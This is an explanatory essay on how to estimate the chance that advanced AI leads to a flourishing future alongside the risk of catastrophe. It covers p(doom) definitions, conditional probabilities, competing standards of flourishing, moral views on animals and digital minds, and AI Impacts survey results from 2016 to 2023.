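# Estimating the chance that advanced AI leads to flourishing, alongside the risk of catastrophe

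## Why does the risk of catastrophe not tell us the chance of a good outcome?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do at least most of the intellectual work humans do. Researchers, company heads and forecasters disagree widely about what it would lead to. Much of the disagreement concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Many people in the debate give a p(doom), their personal probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. They seldom give a probability that AI will lead to a very good future.

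Someone with a p(doom) of 10% thinks there is a 90% chance of no existential catastrophe, but that 90% covers every other outcome, including mediocre, unjust and stagnant futures as well as excellent ones. To estimate the chance of flourishing, they also have to judge how the 90% divides among these futures.

### What people mean by p(doom)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is probably the most cited, according to *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023). It includes both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A catastrophe can therefore happen without extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals that takes power from humans and creates a future of almost no value,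 but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas. Human extinction also does not have to count as a catastrophe. Greaves argues that the loss need not be large if the beings that took humanity's place were also intelligent and sentient (capable of experiences that feel good or bad).

Everyday usage is looser. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The time span varies too. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay by Isaac King, lists several possible meanings, including the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives, assuming it does arrive. Speakers also differ over whether to include disasters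 caused by people misusing an AI that works as intended. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal online poll, only 21 people answered the question of whether the disempowerment of humanity counts as doom, and about 80% of them said it does not.

Two people can give the same p(doom) while expecting very different futures. A commenter on *Taboo p(doom)* imagines two people whose figures might match. One expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms. The other expects humanity to lose its influence slowly, with nobody killed and perhaps everybody living very well, but with almost all of the future's potential value out of reach. The definition of "doom" also determines what the remaining probability covers. If someone counts only extinction and puts p(doom) at 10%, the other 90% still includes permanent dictatorship.

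### Degrees of belief

Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary widely. Axios reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

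None of these numbers is a measured frequency, because humanity has never gone extinct and there are no past cases to count. A forecaster could use the extinction of other species or past causes of mass death, but *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, advises caution with such base rates. It describes p(doom) as a subjective probability, meaning how strongly a person believes something, and compares it with a bet on two sports teams that have never met. A person who gives one team a 20% chance should regard odds of 4 to 1 against it as fair. At those odds, a stake of 1 wins 4 if the team wins, and over many such bets the gains and losses would cancel out. The person need not have used a formula to arrive at 20%, and the number may change from day to day with whatever they have been thinking about, even without new information.

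Numbers are still more precise than words. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she described herself as an optimist. The interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, and she said it was more like 15%. Another self-described optimist might have meant less than 1%, and the word "optimist" alone would not show the difference.

A probability of flourishing is also a degree of belief and has the same weaknesses. It has a further weakness because people may disagree about whether a given future is flourishing even when they know every fact about it, whereas most people would recognise extinction.

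### The chain rule

The arithmetic that connects the two probabilities is short:

P(flourishing) = P(no catastrophe) × P(flourishing given no catastrophe)

The last term is a conditional probability. To estimate it, a forecaster considers only futures without an existential catastrophe and asks how likely flourishing is among them.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Ana thinks a world that avoids catastrophe will probably do very well, and gives it an 80% chance of flourishing. Ben expects such a world to fall far short of what it could achieve, and gives it a 10% chance. Ana's overall estimate for flourishing is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, while Ben's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

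| | Catastrophe | Neither | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 18% | 72% |
| Ben | 10% | 81% | 9% |

Ana and Ben would look the same in a list of p(doom) figures. Better information about the risk would not resolve their disagreement about flourishing either. If both halved their estimate of catastrophe to 5% and changed nothing else, Ana's chance of flourishing would rise to 76% and Ben's to 9.5%. Forecasters can also agree on the chance of flourishing while disagreeing about the risk. One who sees a 55% risk of catastrophe and an 80% chance of flourishing if it is avoided gives flourishing a 36% chance overall, and so does one who puts those figures at 10% and 40%.

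If flourishing is defined to exclude catastrophe, its probability cannot exceed the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99% therefore leaves at most a 0.01% chance of flourishing, while a p(doom) of 10% is compatible with any chance from 0% to 90%.

The formula works only if flourishing and catastrophe exclude each other. Suppose a forecaster counts the slow loss of human influence as a catastrophe because most of the future's potential disappears, and also counts any world in which everyone lives well as flourishing. Some futures then belong to both categories, and the formula needs an extra term, P(catastrophe) × P(flourishing given catastrophe). The formula's two factors may also be related. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, points out that a world which needs rescuing from an extinction-level catastrophe is more likely than others to be uncoordinated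 and poorly directed. Preventing catastrophe in such worlds raises the chance of survival, but it may lower the average quality of the worlds that survive. A forecaster who lowers the risk estimate should therefore check whether the estimated chance of flourishing if catastrophe is avoided still holds.

### Could avoiding catastrophe be nearly enough?

The conditional probability could still be close to 100%. If almost every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless, a world that avoided the worthless ones would almost certainly flourish, and p(doom) would nearly determine the chance of a good outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and traces it to Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. The essay compares the idea to an object near a planet, which either escapes the planet's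 gravity or falls in.

It contrasts this with the case of a single dictator who permanently controls the world. The value of the resulting society would depend mostly on what the dictator wanted, and could fall anywhere on the scale. The society might not improve with time, because the dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. Freer societies could also fall short of the best outcome because of mistaken moral beliefs, self-interest or irreversible decisions by earlier generations. These cases make it hard to believe that societies will inevitably converge on the best path, but they don't show how likely convergence is, which is what Ana and Ben disagree about.

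A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues against an exclusive focus on existential risk, defends something close to Dichotomy on different grounds. The commenter suggests that most arrangements that permanently steer the world away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. This may be right about many cases, but counting them as catastrophes changes both the meaning and the size of the risk. If all of Ben's middling futures qualify, his p(doom) rises from 10% to 91% although his expectations have not changed. We could then work out his chance of flourishing from his p(doom), but only because he has already judged how good each future in which humanity survives would be. His figure would also no longer be comparable with that of someone who uses p(doom)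 to mean the chance of extinction.

The probability of an outcome between catastrophe and flourishing also depends on how high a forecaster sets the bar for flourishing. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* uses the example of Cockaigne, a mythical medieval land where food never ran out and everyone stayed young. A medieval peasant might well take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, yet few people who live in them would call them perfect. A society that looks like utopia to us could fall just as far short of what is possible.

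### Expected value and existential hope

The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it could go, weighted by their probabilities. For instance, if the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, its expected value is 50.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines existential catastrophes and their positive counterparts in the same way. It first tests the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of our descendants, on a hypothetical case. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and no humans survive. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the takeover did most of the damage. The takeover is the catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which seems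 right.

Then they changed the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer in this version. People worried about existential catastrophe would surely want to prevent the takeover, but if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They attributed this difficulty to the fact that potential comes in degrees, and proposed instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

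An invented example shows how the definition works. Before the takeover, the future has an expected value of 100. Life under the regime is worth nothing, but there is a 5% chance of an escape that would restore the full 100. The takeover therefore cuts expected value from 100 to 5, which makes it an existential catastrophe even though escape is still possible. If escape later becomes impossible, expected value falls from 5 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe because it removes all the expected value that was left. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 5 back to 100.

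Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an "existential eucatastrophe" as an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and "existential hope" as the chance of one. They borrowed "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden turn for the better in a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life was an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves lists possible future ones, including the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI.

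Existential hope concerns a gain over what we currently expect, so it differs from the probability of flourishing. A future can be very good without any such gain. Putting numbers into a model from Greaves shows the difference. Suppose the future is worth 100 if some condition is met (say, that humanity builds AI with good values), 10 if it is not, and 0 if humanity goes extinct at once. If the condition has a 50% chance, the expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would subtract 45, so success is an existential eucatastrophe and failure an existential catastrophe. Work that makes success more likely then both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If the condition already has a 95% chance, the expected value is 95.5. Failure would still lower the expected value by 85.5, but success would add only 4.5, too little to count as a eucatastrophe. In that case a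 very good future is almost assured, yet there is hardly any existential hope.

Greaves is also less sure than Cotton-Barratt and Ord that seeking existential hope is a separate kind of work from reducing risk. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that people who prepare the world for whatever obstacles it may face are seeking existential hope. Greaves replies that if those obstacles are further dangers of catastrophe, this preparation is risk reduction. Greaves leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people could help bring about.

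These definitions also differ from the figures that people quote. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, chances that hold whatever anyone believes, while p(doom) is a degree of belief. Greaves illustrates why this matters with a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes for its overthrow. When the public learns the truth, the outlook becomes far worse on their evidence, even though the regime is no more secure than before. Greaves would therefore judge an event by its effects rather than by the bad news it reveals. Similarly, when a forecaster's p(doom) rises after a bad day, their belief has changed, but the world may be no more dangerous than it was.

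### Three choices behind every estimate

A probability of flourishing depends on how good a future must be to count as flourishing. If Ana gives a higher probability than Ben, they might disagree about what will happen, or Ana might count any future in which poverty and war have ended while Ben counts only futures close to the best possible.

Anyone estimating the chance of a good outcome also has to choose whose lives count. A future that is very good for humans may be miserable for animals, or for digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) if they come to exist. This choice can even determine whether an outcome counts as good or bad. Some writers whom Greaves cites hold that humans harm other species so much that early human extinction would be better on balance.

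A forecast also depends on its time horizon. In the first of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's stories, humanity is alive and under surveillance a century after the takeover, but it eventually goes extinct.

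## What would count as flourishing, and for whom?

Forecasters and philosophers use very different standards for flourishing. The lowest requires a clear gain in human welfare compared with today, and a somewhat higher one sets a minimum for how people rate their own lives. The next is "common-sense utopia", a world of abundance and freedom with little suffering, and the highest is a near-best future. The higher standards cover more of what people care about, but it is harder to tell whether a future has met them.

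### Health, wealth and life satisfaction

A forecaster can define the lowest bar using things governments already count, such as deaths, life expectancy and income. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records), asked about several of these measures in June and July 2026. Its panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected that, with rapid progress, yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050, and US life expectancy would rise from 79 to 95 by 2100. On either measure, such a world would be clearly better than today's.

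Welfare would also rise above today's level in a world with slow AI progress, where the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from the same diseases and a life expectancy of 85. Such a rise is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it. To estimate what AI contributes, a forecaster should compare a future with rapid AI progress to one with less, as the survey did.

Averages like these also don't show who gains. Many panellists thought the extra years of life would be spread unevenly across income groups. If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% over the past two decades. The same forecast for emerging and developing economies was close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. These averages don't measure freedom either, so a dictatorship with excellent health care could count as flourishing.

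Health and income matter largely because they help people live well, so a forecaster can also use how people rate their own lives. The Gallup World Poll collects these ratings on the Cantril ladder, where 0 is the worst possible life and 10 is the best. The global average was 5.44 in 2025 and had barely moved in over a decade. A forecaster could set the threshold for flourishing at an average of 7, say, and check later polls against it.

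The panel did not expect it to come close. Most groups of forecasters gave a median forecast for 2040 of about 5.5 to 5.6 in most scenarios, and no median was above 6.1. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor COVID-19 had shifted the global figure much. Some doubted that many people would share in the wealth from AI, and some feared a "crisis in human purpose".

These forecasts of a flat average could mean either that better health and more money will do little for people's lives, or that people will judge their lives by a higher standard. The ladder's top rung is the best life that the person answering can imagine, and that may rise as conditions improve. Someone who expects to live to 95 might rate their life no higher than their grandparents rated theirs, even if they would hate to swap places.

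It can also hide large differences between people. If half the world rated their lives at 9 and the other half at 5, the average would be 7. The poll also covers only those who can answer it, so it excludes animals.

### Common-sense utopia

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), describes a world that many people would probably call ideal. A hundred billion people live there at any time, on Earth or beyond, "all wonderfully happy". They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering the world, and nature on Earth has recovered. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

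A society could have a high average on the Cantril ladder and still fall short of this common-sense utopia if it fought foreign wars or treated farm animals cruelly. Observers could check some of the utopia's conditions, such as whether wars had stopped and whether the law left people free. It would be harder to check whether people were "wonderfully happy", for the same reasons that life ratings are hard to interpret. There is no agreed test for suffering in a machine, so the condition about non-biological beings might be impossible to check.

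The description leaves open what people do with their freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "easygoing liberalism" for the view that this doesn't matter much, and that abundance and individual freedom are basically enough for a future to achieve most of its potential. Many people hold other views. For example, some religious and conservative thinkers would worry that abundance might dissolve traditional or spiritual ways of life, even if everyone was happy with the result. Common-sense utopia also includes no comparison with what else humanity could have achieved, so a future could meet every condition and still be far worse than another that was within reach.

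### Near-best futures

A near-best future has to come close to the best that humanity could achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill also call it a "eutopia". Thomas More coined "utopia" from Greek parts meaning "no place", whereas "eu-" means "good" or "well". A eutopia need not be perfect or unattainable.

Their benchmark is the "best feasible future", which humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. They put it at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so the chance of doing better is only 1 in 10,000. A near-best future has at least 90% of the benchmark's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%.

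Because the percentile comes from a forecaster's own beliefs, different forecasters may be estimating the chance of different outcomes. Suppose Ana thinks civilisation could spread across a galaxy, while Ben is sure it will never leave the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a civilisation that flourished across a whole galaxy could achieve billions of times as much value as one that stayed in the solar system. If people fill the solar system with excellent lives and stop there, Ben may call the result near-best while Ana calls it a tiny fraction of what was possible. Ana could therefore give a near-best future a lower probability than Ben does only because she is more optimistic about what humanity can achieve.

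Nobody could check in the ordinary way whether a future meets this bar, because they would need to know what humanity could have achieved and which moral view to judge it by. MacAskill recommends acting as if we knew next to nothing about the best feasible futures, and thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to one vision now. He would aim instead for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that such a society would face very little existential risk, allow for many moral views, keep many possible futures open, and make major decisions after careful reflection.

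An observer could look for these features without knowing what the ideal future is. But viatopia is a starting position, and a society that reaches it could still choose badly. The probability of reaching viatopia is therefore not the same as the probability of flourishing.

### What makes a life go well?

All of these bars depend on some idea of well-being, meaning how good a life is for the one who lives it. According to hedonism, only conscious experiences matter, so a life goes well if it contains much pleasure and little pain. According to preference-satisfaction theories, well-being consists in getting what you want. On an objective list theory, other things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, are also good for you in themselves.

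Today these accounts usually recommend the same things. Money, education and better health tend to make people feel better, help them get what they want, and make it easier to learn and spend time with friends. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement is an accident of our circumstances. A very advanced civilisation could design new kinds of beings, and might be able to supply pleasure without knowledge or friendship, or satisfy every preference without producing much positive experience.

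One example is a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist could regard this as close to ideal. On an objective list theory, it might lack almost everything of value. On a preference theory, its value depends on what the machines want. If their designers made them want only to stay in bliss, they have everything they want, although some preference theorists might refuse to count desires that designers chose because they were easy to satisfy.

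Conversely, a future where people's lives are full of struggle, achievement, art and close relationships is excellent on an objective list theory. But a hedonist might see it as a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines.

Life ratings fit the preference account best, because people rate their lives by their own standards. An average of 8 on the Cantril ladder would not show that people usually feel good, which is what matters to a hedonist, since someone can be proud of a life that is stressful from hour to hour. It also would not convince an objective list theorist that people were flourishing if the theorist suspected that they had replaced real friendships with flattering chatbots and were pleased with the change.

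### Who counts?

On the narrowest view, only people alive today count. A forecast then needs to cover little beyond their lifetimes, and a wonderful civilisation in the year 3000 is irrelevant. But most of the people who could benefit from a good future don't exist yet, and counting them raises the question of how many there should be.

Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a well-being of 100 each, and another has 1 trillion people with a well-being of 5 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the small population scores 1 trillion and the large one 5 trillion, so the large one is better. Critical-level views subtract some positive level from each person's well-being before adding. If that level is 10, the small population scores 900 billion and the large one minus 5 trillion, even though everyone in the large one has positive well-being.

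Variable-value views combine total and average well-being. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill, Moorhouse and Forethought, 2025), a summary of the essay, MacAskill credits the simplest version to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. It multiplies average well-being by a function of population size that grows ever more slowly as people are added. On this view, the small population could be better because its average is 20 times as high. A forecaster who counts future people therefore can't assume that a future counts as flourishing just because everyone in it is glad to be alive.

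Counting animals may change how we judge the present. Every year, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill think their suffering may well outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being, and that the world may therefore be no better overall than it was centuries ago. This claim is about the balance of good and bad at a given time, not about whether the long-term outlook has improved. It also depends on how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's, and someone who gives it very little weight will still see enormous progress.

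Digital minds could one day outnumber both humans and animals. If people treat them like ordinary software, they might suffer, or just have far worse lives than they could have had. Some philosophers would object to owning digital minds even if those minds enjoyed their work. Stopping a program might also amount to a death, and this could happen on an enormous scale.

Giving digital minds full rights is also risky, because a fast-growing digital population that can vote could soon control how society is run. On the view that human values have special importance, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost. People would have to decide how to treat digital minds even though no policy looks safe on every moral view.

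People also disagree about who should inherit the future. Moorhouse, in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, contrasts a "humanity forever" view with a "worthy successor" view, which he associates with Dan Faggella. To supporters of humanity forever, a future in which AI successors make the decisions might seem empty, even if those successors reflected carefully on morality and did nothing that offended us. Supporters of a worthy successor expect a great future to be radically different from the present, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. The two groups could agree about which catastrophes to prevent and still count opposite outcomes as success.

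### Two different forecasting questions

The chance that humans flourish can therefore be very different from the chance that sentient life as a whole does. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that humans will flourish and, if they do, only a 25% chance that animals and any digital minds will do well too. Her probability that all three groups flourish is 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. Quoting only the 60% would make her seem far more hopeful about the future as a whole than she is.

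The probability of flourishing can also be higher for sentient life than for humans, if flourishing requires only a good overall balance and not that each group does well. Humans could fare badly, or even die out, while a vast population of AI successors enjoyed wonderful lives, and the overall balance would still be good. A forecaster who thought this fairly likely might give human flourishing 30% and a good overall balance 50%.

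Estimating whether humans will flourish requires different evidence from estimating whether sentient life as a whole will. A cure for malaria should make us more hopeful about humans but hardly changes the outlook for chickens. A convincing theory of consciousness could greatly change our estimate for sentient life without changing any prediction about human health or income. The welfare measures in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey all concerned humans, so its results don't answer the question about sentient life as a whole.

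### Is a wonderful world a failure if it could have been better?

Common-sense utopia is an absolute standard, so any future that meets its conditions qualifies, whatever else was possible. The standard for a near-best future is relative, because it depends on the value of the best feasible future. If we discovered that much better futures were feasible than anyone had realised, some futures we had counted as near-best would no longer qualify, but the conditions for common-sense utopia would stay the same.

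Many people will find a high relative bar perverse, because a world without war or poverty could fail to meet it even though almost everyone alive today would be delighted to live there. Moorhouse acknowledges a "missing mood" in scoring futures this way. A low relative score alone is no reason to think that life in a future would be bad. If a future had a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one, its joy and freedom would still be real, and could far exceed all the good humanity has enjoyed so far.

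A thought experiment from MacAskill and colleagues poses a harder problem for the relative bar. They imagine a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best case and a 90% chance of extinction after a few centuries. They admit that their own intuition strongly favours the certain utopia. They also define how much better one future is than another by which gambles would be worth hoping for. If their intuition is right, common-sense utopia must have more than a tenth of the value of the best case, not a tiny fraction of it.

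They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, partly because people can be blind to enormous losses. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments and rigid ranks based on birth. Often it wasn't obvious, even to the victims, that these arrangements were wrong, so their approval would have been poor evidence that their society was good.

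Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are in a similar position today, and that most moral outlooks imply this. Environmentalists see the mass destruction of species. People with a cosmopolitan outlook see millions of children dying each year from easily preventable diseases. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. These views contradict one another, so they can't all be right. But if any one of them is, a large share of the world's population is overlooking a disaster.

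Future losses might be even easier to miss. If a larger civilisation would not benefit the people who already exist, few of them will regret that it never came about. Owners of digital workers might persuade themselves that the workers are mere tools, perhaps with help from AI advisers whose training was biased.

These examples make a good case that a society can approve of itself and still fall far short. They are less convincing as evidence that common-sense utopia falls short, because its definition already excludes most of the historical evils, including war and widespread suffering. Such a society could still contain wrongs that may not involve suffering, such as owning contented digital beings, and could lack goods such as trillions of extra happy lives. Whether the absence of those lives is a loss depends on one's population ethics. Someone who thinks a society is good because its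 members, fully informed, would endorse it may deny that common-sense utopia is missing anything important.

A reader in the discussion thread accepts that near-best futures are rare but questions whether we should aim for them. The reader compares society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and says we should improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better regions, even if it never finds the one small island where everything is nearly perfect. Moorhouse grants that it might be wrong to gamble on the best outcome, for instance by giving one group all the power and hoping it chooses well. He hopes that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements will usually involve the same actions, since both give us reason to oppose the concentration of power.

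A forecaster can avoid the dispute by answering both questions. If Ana gives common-sense utopia a 40% chance and a near-best future a 3% chance, readers don't have to guess whether her 3% means she expects misery.

### One future, four verdicts

Suppose that in 2100 there are 10 billion people who are rich, healthy and free. Wars have ended, and the average rating on the Cantril ladder is 8. People still eat meat from factory farms, where 50 billion animals live in misery. Companies own 100 billion digital workers, which do most of the world's jobs. Nobody knows whether these workers experience anything.

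| Bar | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gain in human welfare | Passes | Records of health and income |
| Average life rating of at least 7 | Passes | Surveys of humans |
| Common-sense utopia | Fails | Suffering on factory farms |
| Near-best future | Probably fails if animals count, unknown if only humans do | Moral views, and what else was possible |

The farms alone rule out common-sense utopia, whatever the digital workers feel. The workers' feelings do matter if flourishing means a good overall balance for all sentient beings. We can see how much by using invented figures to add up well-being on the total view. Each human has a well-being of 8, for a total of 80 billion, and each farmed animal has minus 2, for a total of minus 100 billion.

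If the digital workers have no experiences, the balance is minus 20 billion. If their lives are slightly pleasant, at 1 each, it rises to 80 billion. If they are slightly unpleasant, at minus 1 each, it falls to minus 120 billion. A small difference in the digital workers' experiences can therefore decide whether the world is good or bad on balance.

Someone in 2100 might put the chance that the workers feel nothing at 50%, the chance that their lives are slightly pleasant at 25%, and the chance that their lives are slightly unpleasant at 25%. This person could look up every statistic about human welfare and be certain that humans are flourishing, yet give only a 25% chance that the overall balance is positive. The question about sentient life would still be open for them, even though they were living in the future being forecast.

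On these figures, the world is well short of near-best even if digital lives are slightly pleasant. Closing the factory farms, with everything else unchanged, would raise the balance from 80 billion to 180 billion. If that was feasible, the actual world has at most 44% of the best feasible value, less than the 50% that a mostly-great future needs. On the total view, much happier digital workers could change this, because their combined happiness could be large enough to make the suffering on the farms small by comparison.

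Even if people did close the farms, this world would not count as a common-sense utopia if the digital workers were suffering. It could count as one if they were content, although anyone who thinks it is wrong to own a mind would still see a serious injustice in it.

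## What have AI researchers answered when asked about good and bad outcomes together?

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an extremely good outcome from advanced AI an average probability of 23%, and an extremely bad one 9%. The survey was the largest in a series by AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

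### The five-way question

The question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and give a probability to each of five long-run effects on humanity. These are "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

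Respondents assume that HLMI will exist, so their answers are conditional probabilities. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and who answers 20% for "extremely good", implicitly gives a 10% chance that HLMI will exist and have an extremely good effect.

The question leaves out animals and digital minds. It also sets no date for "the long run", so respondents who expect a terrible decade followed by a golden age have to decide for themselves what the phrase means.

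The example of an extremely bad outcome, extinction, is permanent, but the example of an extremely good one, rapid growth in flourishing, could be a few decades of fast gains in health and wealth, after which society gets stuck far below its potential. A respondent who goes by the example could therefore count a future as extremely good when it meets only the lower bars for flourishing. Another respondent might reserve "extremely good" for something close to utopia and count a world without poverty as "on balance good". The answers don't show how many researchers read the label in each way.

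### Results from 2012 to 2023

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described an earlier poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when the experts expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), what risks they saw in it and how fast it would develop. The experts expected AI to become superintelligent less than 30 years after reaching HLMI.

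*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares AI Impacts' first three surveys with a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same five categories. The full 2023 distribution is in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Figure | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
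|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | Median | 20% | – | – | – | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | Median | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Median | 10% | – | – | – | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Mean | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

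Not everyone in a survey answered this question. In 2022, 559 people did, and in 2023, 2,704.

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Each category has its own median, so the five medians may come from different people and needn't add up to 100%. In 2023 they added up to 75%. The means do add up to 100%, which makes it easier to compare the categories. On average, respondents gave 52% to good outcomes of either kind and 27% to bad ones.

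For extremely good outcomes, the mean of 23% is more than twice the median of 10% because some respondents were far more hopeful than others. At least half gave 10% or less, so the more hopeful half must have averaged at least 36%. For extremely bad outcomes, the same calculation shows that the more worried half averaged at least 13%. Quoting 23% as the typical researcher's view overstates how hopeful most of them are.

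The means also provide a rough estimate of how likely flourishing is if the worst is avoided. Excluding the 9% for extremely bad outcomes leaves 91%, and extremely good outcomes make up about a quarter of that (23 ÷ 91). By this measure, the average researcher is closer to Ben than to Ana, since most of the remaining probability goes to outcomes between the two extremes. The estimate combines the answers of people who disagree widely, so it does not necessarily match any one person's view.

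The median probability researchers gave to extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, while the median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. The median for extremely good outcomes was still 20% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, so the drop may have come later. Their respondents, like those in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML.

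Researchers' views on how good HLMI will be and when it will arrive did not change together. From 2016 to 2022 they became less hopeful, but the date by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed, from 2061 to 2060. In 2023 that date moved up to 2047, but the median probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes stayed the same. The mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

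The four publication venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 probably don't explain the change, because the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample.

### Hopes and fears in the same people

The averages don't show whether optimists and pessimists are separate groups. They would look balanced even if half the respondents were certain of an excellent future and the other half were certain of extinction.

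In the preprint of the 2023 survey results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Overall, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

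Of the 68.3% of respondents who were net optimists, 48% saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. That is about a third of all respondents. Net optimists were still less likely than the others to give such a high estimate. Across the whole sample, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which implies that close to 80% of those who were not net optimists did so.

AI Impacts sums this up as "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". The summary is fair, though the thresholds are low. A respondent who gave 1% to each extreme and 98% to the middle would be among the 64%, but would hardly have high hopes or dire concerns. More than a third of respondents also ruled out at least one of the extremes. Still, the results show that a researcher's optimism is a poor guide to whether they take the risk of disaster seriously.

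### Two ways of asking about the worst outcomes

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, randomly assigning respondents to one of three versions of the question. The general version was about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version was about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third was about the next 100 years.

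| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad effect of HLMI (five-way question) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

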